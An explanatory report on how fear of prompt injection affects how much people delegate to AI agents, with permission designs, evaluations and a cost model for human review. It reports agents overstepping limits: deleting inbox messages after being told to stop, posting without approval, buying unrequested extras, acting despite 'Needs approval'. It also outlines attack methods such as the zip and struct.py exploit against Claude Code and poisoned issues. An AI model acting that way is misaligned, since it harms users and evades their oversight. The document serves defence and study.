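# How security fears shape how much people delegate to AI agents

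## AI agents, permissions and the fear of prompt injection

An AI agent is an AI system with tools that let it take actions, such as running code, sending email or buying things. Researchers have not agreed on a definition; this one follows Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study of how people use the company's Claude models. A chatbot without tools produces text and leaves a person to decide what to do with it, while an agent can change files, accounts and bookings itself. Many agents write software. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, for example, run commands and edit files for programmers. Others handle everyday tasks. Meta's Muse works across a person's email, calendar, payment, health, shopping and smart-home apps, the reporter Katie Paul wrote when it launched in September 2026.

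Delegation means giving an agent a task and the permissions needed to complete it. Autonomy is how much the agent may do without a person approving each step. Someone can delegate a large task but grant very little autonomy by insisting on approving every step. The 289 US adults surveyed in *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) often wanted the agent to do much of the work while a person stayed involved or kept the final say.

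An agent's autonomy is hard to measure. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. They first tried a scale based on the user's role, with five levels in order: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. Pilot participants found it slow and hard to interpret, so the final survey used a plain five-point scale from close supervision to independent work.

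The permissions that make an agent useful also let it do harm. Security researchers are particularly worried about prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material an agent reads so that the agent serves the attacker instead of its user. It is not clear how fear of such attacks affects delegation. People might tighten limits where the danger is greatest, tighten them and then work around them, turn down help that was safe, or carry on much as before. To distinguish these responses, we first need to know what a limit on an agent consists of.

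### Where a person can set limits

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise an agent through a scripted day, with tasks like answering the morning's email, keeping the calendar in order and booking a ride to the airport for an afternoon flight.

The user first decides what the agent can access. Answering email requires the inbox, and booking a ride requires some way to pay, but neither task requires bank statements. Products differ in how precisely they let people limit access. Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026) reports that Muse permissions can cover a single task, service, transaction or period of time. For holiday research, OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* (2025) recommends the logged-out mode of the company's Atlas browser, in which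 the agent works without being signed in to any site.

Wang, Li and Tian (2026) examined 21 agent products in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* and found some form of scope setting in 16, more than any other kind of limit. Its weakness is that each click on "always allow" widens the boundary, and the products have no systematic way to narrow it again. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) could find no way inside Claude Cowork, a desktop agent, to withdraw a session's access to a folder once the session had it.

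The user also decides which actions need consent. In a permission prompt, the agent asks the user to approve or refuse one action before taking it. In the airport example, the agent might read the inbox freely but ask before sending a reply or paying for the ride. The Claude chatbot has three settings for each permission: "Always allow", "Needs approval" and "Blocked". One group in Yan's experiment wrote similar rules (allow, ask or never) for spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information.

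Axios reports that Meta's executives recognised that people who must approve every small action may stop paying attention and approve by reflex, a problem usually called approval fatigue. Muse therefore asks for approval before sensitive actions and lets lower-risk ones proceed if the user has authorised them before.

Another question is whether the agent may run unattended. A person on the way to the airport may not see a prompt for half an hour, and in the meantime the agent either waits or goes ahead. Auto-approve means any setting that lets an agent act without a person approving each action. Some of these settings remove every check. Others use automated review, in which a separate model checks each action and blocks those that look harmful. Automated review became the default for Claude Code's individual and team subscribers in August 2026, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now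 the default in Claude Code* (2026). OpenAI's Watch Mode, by contrast, requires the user's attention on sensitive sites, such as a bank's, and pauses the agent if the user switches to another tab.

After an agent finishes a task, the user can check the sent folder, the calendar and the receipt. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115. Practitioners set limits in advance, watched the agent work and reviewed the results. Their scrutiny varied with trust, the importance of the task, time pressure and the consequences of an action. They understood agents mainly through what they could observe, and were less sure about data use and other activity they couldn't see.

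That uncertainty limits what a later review can catch. A user can easily spot and correct a misplaced calendar entry. They can also see that a reply went to the wrong person, but they can't take it back. If an agent read their bank statements while booking a taxi, they may find no sign that it did.

Reading those statements would be overreach, which is when an agent does more than its user asked for, whether or not an attacker is involved. Yan's simulated agent attempted 18 actions, but the day's goals required only 11. The other seven were overreach, though some look helpful. The agent tried to call the airport to confirm the flight, add $12 of travel insurance, buy a $25 lounge pass, and read recent bank transactions to help with the trip budget. It also tried to post publicly that the user was travelling.

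A user who allows all spending so that an agent can pay for a ride has technically also allowed it to buy a lounge pass. Salerno and colleagues argue that permission systems should distinguish what an agent may do from what its user intended.

### How prompt injection works

OpenAI gives a mild example. A user asks an agent to research apartments that meet certain criteria, but someone has planted an instruction in one listing to choose it regardless of what the user wants. If the attack succeeds, the agent recommends a worse apartment, and the recommendation looks like any other.

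*Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), explains that current agents generally combine trusted instructions and task data into a single input. In the airport example, the model receives the user's request and the contents of the emails together, as text. A stranger can write one of those emails. If the model treats a sentence in it as a command, the agent carries out the command with the permissions the user granted for the trip. CAISI calls this agent hijacking.

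An attacker needs a way to influence the agent and an action worth hijacking. OpenAI's *Designing agents to resist prompt injection* calls these a source and a sink. An email inbox is a source because strangers can write to it, and the ability to send mail is a sink because it can carry private data out. An agent that reads the inbox but cannot send, delete or pay is much less useful to an attacker, though it could still give its user a slanted summary.

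Prompt injection differs from an ordinary agent mistake, such as booking a ride for the wrong hour, because someone intends it. The attacker picks the outcome, can try again after a failure, and can look for weaknesses in each new model. A success rate measured with old attacks may therefore be a poor guide to new ones. Even in a single July 2026 test that Anthropic commissioned, average success rates ranged from zero to 19% depending on the model and its settings. Any agent that reads outside material is a possible target, even when its user's request is sensible.

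Users may also never notice an attack. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure?*, had 303 people work with compromised agents on realistic tasks, such as choosing a job candidate or managing email. Only 8.6% noticed the attack. The researchers contrast this with phishing, where an unsolicited message gives its reader a reason to be suspicious. Someone who has delegated a task mostly checks whether it is done. In one of their examples, a hijacked mail agent steals information and then deletes the evidence.

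The 8.6% figure comes from a laboratory study of attacks designed to blend in with the work, so people may catch cruder attacks more often. But if most victims notice nothing, people are more likely to learn about prompt injection from news reports and vendors' warnings than from their own losses. Their fear could then depend more on how much coverage prompt injection gets than on how dangerous it is.

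In November 2025, OpenAI wrote that it had not yet seen attackers adopt prompt injection in significant numbers. By August 2026, *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reported that criminals were developing tools to use it against agents.

### The fears that surveys run together

Someone who tells a survey that agents are risky could have any of several things in mind.

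| Fear | In the email and airport task | Attacker involved? |
|---|---|---|
| Hijacking | The agent obeys instructions hidden in an email | Always |
| Data leak | Private messages or bank details reach the wrong person | Sometimes |
| Unintended action | The agent buys a lounge pass that the user never asked for | Sometimes |
| Plain error | The agent books the ride for the wrong hour | No |
| Loss of control | The agent keeps deleting messages after the user tells it to stop | Sometimes |

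At least one user has already lost control of an AI agent. Yan recounts that a safety researcher told an open-source agent to confirm before acting, but it began deleting messages from her real inbox and kept going when she told it to stop.

Hijacking and data leaks are always security fears. A leak counts even if nobody planned it, because information has reached people who should not have it. Plain errors are a matter of competence. Unintended actions and loss of control concern whether the agent stays within its instructions, and they become security problems when an attacker causes or exploits them.

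A real incident can fall into several of these categories at once. In March 2026 a software engineer at Meta used an in-house agent to analyse a colleague's technical question on an internal forum. The agent posted its answer without the engineer's approval, Futurism reported, and the answer contained inaccurate information. Another employee acted on it, and for almost two hours engineers without authorisation had access to sensitive company and user data. According to NDTV's *Rogue AI Agent At Meta Exposes Sensitive Data*, the incident triggered a security alert of the second-highest severity. It involved an unintended action, an error and a data leak, with no reported attacker.

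Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives four reasons an agent might take a dangerous action: overeagerness, an honest mistake, prompt injection, and a misaligned model (one that pursues its own goal). All the incidents it cites from the company's internal log, including an attempt to run migrations against a production database, came from overeagerness.

The sensible response depends on which fear a person has. Someone worried about errors can check a booking the agent made, but that check won't stop an email from inducing the agent to forward a bank statement. To prevent that, the user has to restrict what the agent reads or what it can send.

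People often limit what they delegate for reasons unrelated to security. Developers surveyed by Wu and colleagues stepped in when an agent misunderstood the task, chose an unsuitable approach or changed more than they had requested. In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, people wanted less automation when they thought it would make an activity less fulfilling. Low delegation alone is therefore weak evidence that people fear attackers.

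### What people say, what they permit and how closely they look

Research on delegation measures three things: what people say they would allow, what their settings allow, and how closely they review an agent's requests for approval. A finding about one does not carry over to the others.

Evidence of what people say they would allow AI agents to do comes from surveys and scenarios. Wu and colleagues cite an earlier survey that asked 448 Microsoft developers what levels of autonomy they would accept, but not how much they gave the agents they were already using.

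Settings determine what the software permits, but users may be wrong about them. Michael and Roesner set the Claude chatbot to "Needs approval", and it created an email draft without asking. When they asked why, it replied that it had inferred permission from their request. Settings can also change without any change in users' fears. When automated review became Claude Code's default, new sessions gave the agent more autonomy for subscribers who had never chosen a default.

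How much attention people pay to an agent's actions is harder to observe. Among the developers who told Wu and colleagues that they carefully reviewed most or all of the code an agent wrote, 61% also said they often approved at least one type of agent action without close review.

Anthropic found that new users of Claude Code ran about 20% of their sessions on full auto-approve, while users with around 750 sessions did so more than 40% of the time. But the experienced users also interrupted more turns (stretches of work by the agent), around 9% compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise the agent, from approving each step to intervening when something goes wrong. That is plausible, but users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections, so the figures are not evidence that experienced users watch for attacks.

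In Yan's experiment, participants who wrote their own rules mostly chose "ask", but when the agent asked, they approved most of its overreaching requests. An "ask" rule therefore restrains an agent only if the person who sees the prompt is willing to refuse.

Trust and reliance differ in much the same way. Trust is what people say they feel about a system, while reliance is how often they use or follow it. Research on automation distinguishes appropriate reliance from misuse, which is relying on a system more than its performance warrants, and disuse, which is neglecting a system that would help.

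Trust is one of several things that affect how much people rely on AI agents. A traveller who is late for a flight may let an agent book the ride despite distrusting it, while someone who trusts the agent entirely may still plan a trip by hand because they enjoy it. Habit also affects reliance, and Salerno and colleagues warn designers against treating repeated approvals as a stable preference, since users may be approving out of fatigue.

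In the experiment by Li and colleagues, 97% of participants trusted AI agents and 75.3% felt confident they could perceive AI risks, but very few noticed the attack they faced. The researchers also found that awareness of risk often did not lead to protective behaviour. People who hear about an attack may sincerely report less trust the next day but keep using the same agent with the same settings.

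## What a well-calibrated limit on an agent would look like

A well-calibrated limit restricts an agent's autonomy in proportion to expected harm, which is the size of a possible loss multiplied by its probability. A user with calibrated limits might let an agent sort newsletters unattended but keep much closer control of one that pays suppliers. Without a standard like this, we can't say whether someone's fear of prompt injection is excessive or too mild.

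### When review pays for itself

A run is one task that an agent carries out from start to finish. Let r be the chance that the agent meets hostile content during a run, and s the chance that the attack then succeeds. The chance of a successful attack during a run is then r × s. If the user loses L in such an attack, the average loss per run is r × s × L when nobody checks the agent's work.

Now suppose a person reviews the agent's actions before they take effect and stops a share d of the harmful ones. The average loss falls by r × s × d × L. The review costs c, mostly in the person's time, and the user pays that cost on every run, including the great majority in which nothing is wrong. Review is therefore worth its cost when

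c < r × s × d × L

Dividing c by r × s × d gives the break-even loss. If an attack could cost more than that, review pays.

The formula covers only hijacking. A reviewer also catches plain errors and overreach, so review can be worthwhile on tasks where the risk of hijacking alone would not justify it. The formula also treats a 1-in-1,000 chance of losing $50,000 as equivalent to a certain loss of $50. Someone who could not absorb a $50,000 loss might reasonably pay more than $50 to avoid the risk, as people do when they insure a house.

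A user should keep a task if delegating it would have negative value both with and without review. Let B be what the user gains by giving the run to an agent instead of doing the work by hand. Delegating without review is worth B − r × s × L. Delegating with review is worth B − c − r × s × (1 − d) × L, where the last term is the expected loss from attacks the reviewer misses.

Before giving up on delegation, though, the user can lower r or L by limiting what the agent can reach. An agent that reads nothing written by outsiders has an r close to zero. A $100 limit on the card that pays for the airport ride caps the loss from a fraudulent payment at $100. But the limit doesn't stop a hijacked agent from forwarding the user's password-reset emails, so L depends on everything the agent can reach, including things the task doesn't require.

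### A worked example

A July 2026 evaluation that Anthropic commissioned and published provides values for s. Trajectory Labs, an outside testing company, ran 72 indirect prompt injection scenarios 10 times per model, for 720 attempts each, and kept the scenarios hidden from Anthropic. An attack counted as successful if, outside a test, it would have led to an irreversible action that could harm the user, such as leaking sensitive data, financial fraud or credential phishing.

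| Product and mode | Model | Check on each action | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, auto mode | Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 | Automated review | 0% |
| Claude Code, permissions bypassed | Anthropic's latest models at the time | None | 0.09% on average |
| Codex, Auto-review | GPT-5.6 Sol | Automated review | 5.83% |
| Codex, Full Access | GPT-5.6 Sol | None | 19.03% |

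Anthropic sells one of the two products in this comparison. The evaluation used attacks optimised against Claude Opus 4.7, an older Anthropic model that was not among those tested. This could have favoured either company, because attacks built on one Claude model might also work on its successors, but Anthropic might have fixed the weaknesses they exploited. None of the tested models faced attacks designed specifically for it. Trajectory Labs also gave both products the same browser connection, which left out the safeguards in each company's own browser extension.

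This example assumes that one run in 1,000 encounters hostile content and that review costs $0.50 per run, or 36 seconds of someone's time at $50 an hour. It uses 5.83% for s, the rate for Codex with Auto-review, and 13.6% for d, the share of dangerous commands that people caught in an Anthropic experiment with paid testers.

At those rates, an attack succeeds about once in 17,000 runs. A reviewer who catches 13.6% of successful attacks stops one in about every 126,000 runs. Reviewing that many runs at 50 cents each costs about $63,000, so review breaks even when a successful attack would cost that much. With s at 19.03%, the break-even loss falls to about $19,300. Anthropic's automated review blocked 89% of the same commands. With d at 89% and s back at 5.83%, the break-even loss is about $9,600. That figure is probably too high, since automated review takes computing time instead of a person's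 attention and should cost less than 50 cents a run.

Only s and d are measurements, and they come from different tests. The value of s comes from injection attacks on an OpenAI product, while d is how often people and Anthropic's software stopped clearly dangerous commands in a coding study. A hijacked agent's request may look much more ordinary than those commands, and then people would catch fewer than 13.6%.

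The $63,000 figure also uses a mismatched rate. The 5.83% rate already includes OpenAI's automated review, so a human reviewer would see only the attacks that got past it. The 19.03% rate fits a person reviewing alone much better. Comparing the two rates suggests that Auto-review stopped about 69% of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded, several times the share that the human testers caught in the other study.

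A low d matters most when the stakes are high. With s at 5.83% and a possible loss of $1 million, the average loss per run is about $58. Human review costs 50 cents and removes about $8 of that, so it is worth paying for, but it still leaves an average loss of about $50. Unless the agent saves the user more than that per run, the user should narrow its access or do the work by hand. With a possible loss of $500, the average loss is about three cents, so reviewing to stop injection costs far more than it saves.

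### How much the success rate varies

The models in the July evaluation soon had successors. Anthropic published its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 on 1 September, and OpenAI published *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) on 7 October. According to *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026), OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Sol was 97.13% robust to indirect injection, which arrives in material an agent reads, and 99.99% robust to direct injection.

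If robustness means the share of attacks that fail, s for GPT-6 Sol would be 2.87%, and human review would break even at a loss of about $128,000, roughly twice the earlier figure. The July evaluation used different attacks, and a different definition of success could account for some of the gap, so the increase is not evidence that OpenAI halved the risk.

Other tests from the summer of 2026 found much higher rates. Vaughan (2026) describes IssueTrojanBench, a benchmark that Singh, Yang and Chen published in July. They put malicious requests into issues, the descriptions of bugs and requested features that programmers give to coding agents. One request was to install a disguised software package that the project supposedly needed. Across 4,176 runs against Cursor, Claude Code and Codex Desktop, 66.5% of the malicious requests got past every guardrail.

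That rate is so high partly because the malicious text was in the task itself. An agent has good reason to distrust a command buried in a web page, but it is supposed to follow the instructions in an issue. The benchmark also showed that the model's refusal to comply gave more protection than the surrounding software did.

A single good attack can also do far better than the average. On 27 August, less than three weeks after Anthropic published its zero in 720, Willison (2026) reported in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* that the security researcher Johann Rehberger had an attack that worked 80% of the time. It tricks Claude Code into unpacking a zip archive and then running code that imports base64, a standard component of Python. Base64 loads another component called struct, and Python runs a file named struct.py from the attacker's archive instead of the real one. Willison adds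 that in a few cases auto mode blocked the agent's own attempt to stop the harmful code.

Rehberger's result and the July evaluation are compatible because the first is for a single attack that a specialist developed, while the second is an average over 72 scenarios. But criminals can copy whatever works, so once an effective attack circulates, its success rate is a better guide to a user's risk than the average.

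The result of zero successes is also less precise than it looks. If the 720 attempts were independent, the true success rate could be as high as about 0.4%. But they were 72 scenarios repeated 10 times each, and if repeats of a scenario tend to end the same way, the true rate could be as high as about 4%. Willison, who worries more about prompt injection than about agents doing damage by accident, had responded to Anthropic's announcement by saying he would love to believe the company had solved the problem.

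The next table keeps r at 1 in 1,000 and c at $0.50, and changes only the success rate and the catch rate.

| Where the success rate comes from | s | Break-even loss, d = 13.6% | Break-even loss, d = 89% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, permissions bypassed | 0.09% | $4.1 million | $620,000 |
| GPT-6 Sol, as Cross reports | 2.87% | $128,000 | $19,600 |
| Codex, Auto-review | 5.83% | $63,000 | $9,600 |
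| Codex, Full Access | 19.03% | $19,300 | $3,000 |
| IssueTrojanBench, as Vaughan reports | 66.5% | $5,500 | $840 |
| Rehberger's attack, as Willison reports | 80% | $4,600 | $700 |

A user who believes the first row should hardly ever review an agent's work to stop prompt injection, while one who believes the last row should review it whenever a few thousand dollars are at risk. Both rows describe Claude Code in the summer of 2026, but in different modes.

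### Why users can't know their own risk

An attack's success rate depends on how many tries the attacker gets. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that in a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan, a single strong attack got through 4.7% of the time, but the rate rose to 33.6% with ten attempts and 63% with 100. Newer models have done much better. The Decoder later reported that the rate on a Gray Swan test allowing 15 attempts fell from 5.5% for Claude Opus 4.8 to 2.0% for Opus 5, and that no attack succeeded in 129 browser scenarios. Still, a user can't know whether an attacker will send one malicious email or 100.

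The right limit also depends on how the agent works. In February 2026, the technology news site VentureBeat reported that Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attacks in a constrained coding environment. When the same model operated a computer through its graphical interface, with extended thinking on and no safeguards, a single attack succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, the rate had reached 78.6%, or 57.1% with safeguards. Someone who had safely used the model for programming for months would therefore have learned little about whether it was safe to let it operate websites.

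Users can learn little about the risk from personal experience, even when nothing changes. At the rates in the worked example, a person who gives an agent 20 tasks every day would suffer one successful attack in a little over two years. If they noticed attacks as rarely as participants did in the experiment by Li and colleagues (8.6%), they would expect to wait about 27 years before noticing one. Some attacks can't be noticed as they happen. EchoLeak, a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot that Cross describes, allowed an attacker to extract data without the user doing anything.

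Products change long before anyone could gather that much experience. In a footnote to the July results, Anthropic warns that OpenAI had released a new version of Auto-review the week before publication and that the results might now differ. Anthropic was also changing its own product, auto mode. In a two-week pilot, the safety organisation Apollo Research attacked auto mode with synthetic examples, Anthropic strengthened it, and Apollo tested it again. The share of attacks that automated review missed fell from 12% to 7%. Neither figure describes ordinary use, because Apollo had built the attacks to find weaknesses, but a measurement taken before the pilot would have been wrong after it.

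The other inputs are also uncertain. There is evidence that r is above zero. Hyrax's *Prompt Injection Is Architectural. Your Model Can't Save You* (2026) relays research by the security company Zscaler, which documented two active injection campaigns against coding agents in July. When Zscaler tested 26 models, four made payments to the attackers' accounts after reading hidden instructions on malicious websites. These findings show that agents can meet hostile content outside laboratories, but not how often they do. If the true r is 1 in 100,000 instead of 1 in 1,000, every break-even loss in the table is 100 times higher.

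For the loss L, Cross gives a figure attributed to IBM: a breach caused by prompt injection costs $5.89 million on average. At that loss, review would be worthwhile in every row of the table. But the figure covers breaches at organisations, and a household with a hijacked email agent would usually lose far less.

Researchers' estimates of the risk differ by more than a factor of 100, so ordinary users can't be expected to match their limits to a specific number. They can still rank risks. Suppose an agent that answers email from strangers has access to either a card with a $100 limit or an account holding $100,000. If an attacker has the same chance of success in both cases, the expected loss from theft is 1,000 times greater with the account, whatever that chance is. Users can also tell roughly how much of what an agent reads comes from strangers and which of its actions they could undo.

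We can therefore fairly test whether fear produces calibrated limits by checking whether people tighten them as the possible loss, the exposure to strangers and the difficulty of reversal increase. Judging whether the limits are strict enough overall is much harder. One person may refuse to connect an agent to their inbox while another connects it and reviews nothing, and both choices could be reasonable for some plausible values of r and s. Vendors and large employers are better placed to decide how strict limits should generally be, because they can run their own attacks and repeat them when a product changes.

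### What government agencies advise

Official advice relies mainly on the consequences of an action, which users can judge more easily than the chance of an attack. On 1 May 2026, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA, 2026) announced *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services*, which it wrote with the US National Security Agency and the cyber security agencies of Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand. The paper is for governments, operators of critical infrastructure and businesses.

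In guidance published by the Australian Signals Directorate, the agencies tell organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, and never to grant them broad or unrestricted access. Organisations should give an agent the fewest privileges its task requires, expand its autonomy in stages, and be able to withdraw that autonomy after failures. The agencies also suggest asking whether a repetitive task needs an agent at all, since simplifying or dropping the task may be safer.

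The agencies want a person to approve actions where an error would be costly or hard to reverse, such as resetting a system, sending data out of a network or deleting critical records. Designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions need approval. The agencies recommend making that decision by classifying actions by potential impact, likelihood and reversibility. This is close to the reasoning behind the formula, but without the numbers.

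One of the paper's hypothetical cases shows why limited access matters. An organisation gives a procurement agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts, and evaluates those permissions only once, at the start. An attacker then compromises a minor tool the agent uses, and through it gains the power to change contracts and approve payments. The records look legitimate because every action is logged under the agent's trusted identity. A human reviewer might well miss this, but the attacker could not have approved payments through an agent that lacked permission to approve them.

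The agencies acknowledge that current testing can establish little, because results may shift with small changes in wording, differ between scenarios and capture only part of real deployment. They advise organisations to put "resilience, reversibility and risk containment" ahead of efficiency until methods and standards mature.

That is sensible for a power company, which could suffer an enormous loss. As a rule for everyone, it is stricter than the formula, which allows a moderately risky task if the agent saves enough time and the user can limit the damage. It also leaves each organisation to decide what counts as "low-risk".

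In August the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) extended the advice to individuals, telling them to restrict agents to low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. It was discussing an agent that had removed another customer from a waiting list to fulfil its user's request. The user had not explicitly approved the removal, and the agent could not reverse it. The directorate described this as an agent finding an unintended shortcut, so even a perfect defence against prompt injection would not have prevented it.

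## Four views of what fear does to delegation

The agencies' advice only helps if worried people act on their worries sensibly. Researchers, vendors and market analysts hold four different views on whether they do. The calibration view is that fear leads people to tighten limits where an agent could do the most harm. The workaround view is that fear leads to limits that people then bypass. The over-caution view is that fear keeps people from delegating work that agents could do well. The mostly-talk view is that people voice their fears but use agents much as they would have anyway.

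These are not rival camps. Anthropic alone has published arguments for three of the four.

### The calibration view: fear sets sensible limits

On this view, users can set good limits without knowing how likely an attack is, because they can see what an action would affect and whether they could undo it.

Software practitioners seem to reason this way. Nearly all of those Salerno and colleagues surveyed were more willing to grant read-only access than other kinds, and most were more willing to agree when the agent worked in an isolated environment. Most were less willing to let it delete files or do something unrelated to the task. Over half would never give it administrator rights or sensitive data. One interviewee asks an agent to justify a proposed deletion and, if the reason is good, prefers to do the deleting personally. This person also keeps backups to recover from mistakes. All of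 these distinctions concern how large a loss could be or how hard it would be to reverse.

The calibration view also explains why people loosen control over time. New users don't know where an agent tends to go wrong, and approving each step is one way to learn. After hundreds of sessions, they know which work needs watching and can leave the rest to the agent. Anthropic gave this explanation in February 2026 for its experienced users' shift from approving steps to interrupting. It argued that effective oversight means being able to intervene when it matters, and that requiring people to approve every action would add friction without necessarily making anyone safer.

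Data from Anthropic's own staff provide some support. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. If staff had loosened control recklessly, their results should have got worse. But a Claude model judged which tasks had succeeded, and an agent can complete a task successfully and still leak information along the way.

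Anthropic also gave reasons not to generalise from these users. Claude Code's default at the time was to ask before each action, so some of the shift may just reflect people changing a setting they never liked. Software is unusually easy to check, because a programmer can run it. In law, medicine or finance, checking an agent's work may take as much expertise as doing it, and people may loosen control more slowly.

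A more serious difficulty is that people can only learn from harm they notice. Adams and Sasse (1999), in *Users Are Not the Enemy*, studied how employees handled passwords, using 139 questionnaire responses and 30 interviews at two companies. At one company, where threats were evident, staff took exemplary care of their own passwords. Elsewhere, people who saw no attacks tended to assume there were none. One manager, who had "no visibility" of any hacking, did not think it was a problem.

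The calibration view is more plausible for overreach and plain errors than for the attacks that security researchers fear most. A user who finds that an agent has deleted a folder will probably be more careful next time. But most victims of prompt injection notice nothing, so after hundreds of apparently clean sessions someone could loosen control whether or not the agent had been hijacked.

### The workaround view: people get round the limits

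A programmer asks Claude Code to refactor a program's login code. According to Wang and colleagues, this one request can trigger dozens of permission prompts, one for each file the agent changes and each command it runs. Each prompt interrupts the programmer's own work. Before long, the programmer is clicking OK mechanically, like what the researchers call an "OK-button machine".

Reading permission prompts more carefully might not help much. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), which analyses user reports of problems with agents and files, points out that the prompts show a command but not what it will do to the user's files. A request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains. Some users knowingly accept the risk of "YOLO mode", an auto-approve setting with no checks, because the alternative is hundreds of prompts per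 session.

The argument is much older than AI agents and comes from usable security, the study of how security measures work when ordinary people have to use them. Adams and Sasse found that employees who had to change their passwords every month wrote them down or chose ones that were easy to guess. People who got round one rule also lost respect for the others and became more likely to reveal their passwords. Security departments concluded that users were careless and introduced stricter rules, which took more effort and gave people more reason to evade them.

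Herley (2009) argued in *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities* that ignoring security advice is often rational. Everyone who follows the advice spends time on it every day, but it helps only the few who would otherwise have become victims. Suppose an attack hits 1% of users a year and each victim loses ten hours. The average loss is six minutes per user per year, or just under one second a day. A precaution that takes each user longer than that takes more time than it saves, even if it works perfectly.

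The same arithmetic applies to permission prompts. Someone who reads 50 prompts a day, at five seconds each, spends about 25 hours a year on them. If 1% of users suffered an attack each year, reading the prompts would be worthwhile only if an attack did at least as much harm as losing 2,500 hours, even for a reader who caught every attack. An attack that empties a savings account could do that much harm, but for most of what agents do, a user who stops reading the prompts may have made a reasonable choice.

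Herley adds that users often don't bear the loss themselves. American banks, for instance, refund most online fraud. By this reasoning, employees should be especially quick to approve an agent's actions, since a leak of company data mostly hurts the company. That fits poorly with Salerno and colleagues' survey, in which 30.8% of practitioners said they were more careful at work than on personal projects. Employees can also lose their jobs or their colleagues' respect, and Herley doesn't count those losses.

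Willingness to comply can also run out. For *The Compliance Budget* (2008), Beautement, Sasse and Wonham interviewed 17 employees of two large companies about why they did or did not follow security policies. They concluded that people weigh the drawbacks and benefits to themselves, and described a threshold beyond which compliance declines. If that is right, a needless prompt not only wastes five seconds but also uses up patience that the user will need later, when the agent asks to send a bank statement to a stranger.

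People who accept this explanation still disagree about the solution. Wang and colleagues want to keep human approval but ask for it less often and more clearly. They cite browser warnings about insecure websites as a precedent. Most people ignored the early versions, and some experts proposed getting rid of the warnings altogether. Researchers instead simplified the wording, showed the warnings less often and made the safe choice automatic, and more people complied.

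Anthropic has gone further and replaced most approvals with automated review. In August 2026, it justified the change by noting that users approved 97% of permission prompts, which suggested that many were clicking by reflex. A high approval rate is weak evidence by itself, since most requests are harmless. The stronger evidence is that users rejected 39% of the plans Claude submitted for approval, so people do push back when they have something meaningful to judge.

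Wang and colleagues object that an attacker who can fool an agent may also be able to fool the model that checks it. To reduce this risk, Anthropic gives its reviewer the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the web pages and emails the agent has read, so instructions hidden there don't reach it directly. Rehberger showed that this doesn't stop every attack. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves, so its position is closer to that of Wang and colleagues than it first appears.

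### The over-caution view: fear restrains too much

Models can handle more autonomy than people give them in practice, a gap Anthropic calls a deployment overhang. Anthropic based the idea on two comparisons in its February study.

A turn is the time Claude Code works before it stops or someone interrupts it. Half of all turns lasted less than about 45 seconds, but the longest, roughly one in 1,000, grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. If better models had caused the whole increase, turn length should have jumped whenever Anthropic released a new one. It rose smoothly, which suggests that existing models could already have worked for longer and that users were gradually letting them.

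The other comparison uses an estimate by METR, an organisation that measures the length of tasks AI systems can complete. METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.5, a model from late 2025, had a 50% chance of completing tasks that take a person nearly five hours. In practice, even the longest turns in Claude Code were far shorter.

Anthropic warns that these figures are not directly comparable. METR's five hours is the time a human would need, and an agent might do the same work in 30 minutes. METR also tested models in settings where mistakes had no consequences. Someone whose agent fails half the time has a good reason to give it shorter tasks, even if they don't fear attackers. The smooth rise is better evidence of an overhang, but product improvements and more ambitious projects could also have contributed to the rise.

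An overhang may also have causes other than fear. OpenAI's *AI for self empowerment* (2026) describes a similar "capability overhang", the gap between what AI systems can do and the value people get from them. It attributes the gap to access and to what it calls agency, the ability and incentive to use AI in real work. OpenAI's chief economist, Ronnie Chatterji, told a conference that workers choose tasks that are too small or too big (Semafor, *AI's challenge is not the tech, but the user*, 2026). The analyst Benedict Evans, quoted by Willison (2026), thinks talk of a gap is a way to avoid admitting that the product doesn't yet clearly meet a need.

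The case for fear as the cause is stronger in payments. Forrester's *Consumers Aren't Ready To Delegate Payments To AI Agents* calls trust "the real barrier". Forrester surveyed online adults in the US, Britain and Canada in April 2026, and three-quarters were uncomfortable with an agent completing a purchase by itself, even if they could set spending limits and rules first. A spending limit should cap the loss from a bad purchase, so if people refuse anyway, their caution looks out of proportion to the harm.

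Forrester expects this reluctance to last, and cites Apple Pay as a precedent. Apple Pay was fast, convenient and more secure than a card, and the pandemic gave people another reason to pay without contact. Yet it took more than a decade for one in four surveyed American adults to report buying something with it in the previous three months. On the over-caution view, people could be just as slow to adopt agents, however good the agents become. But Apple Pay may have spread slowly simply because cards already worked well.

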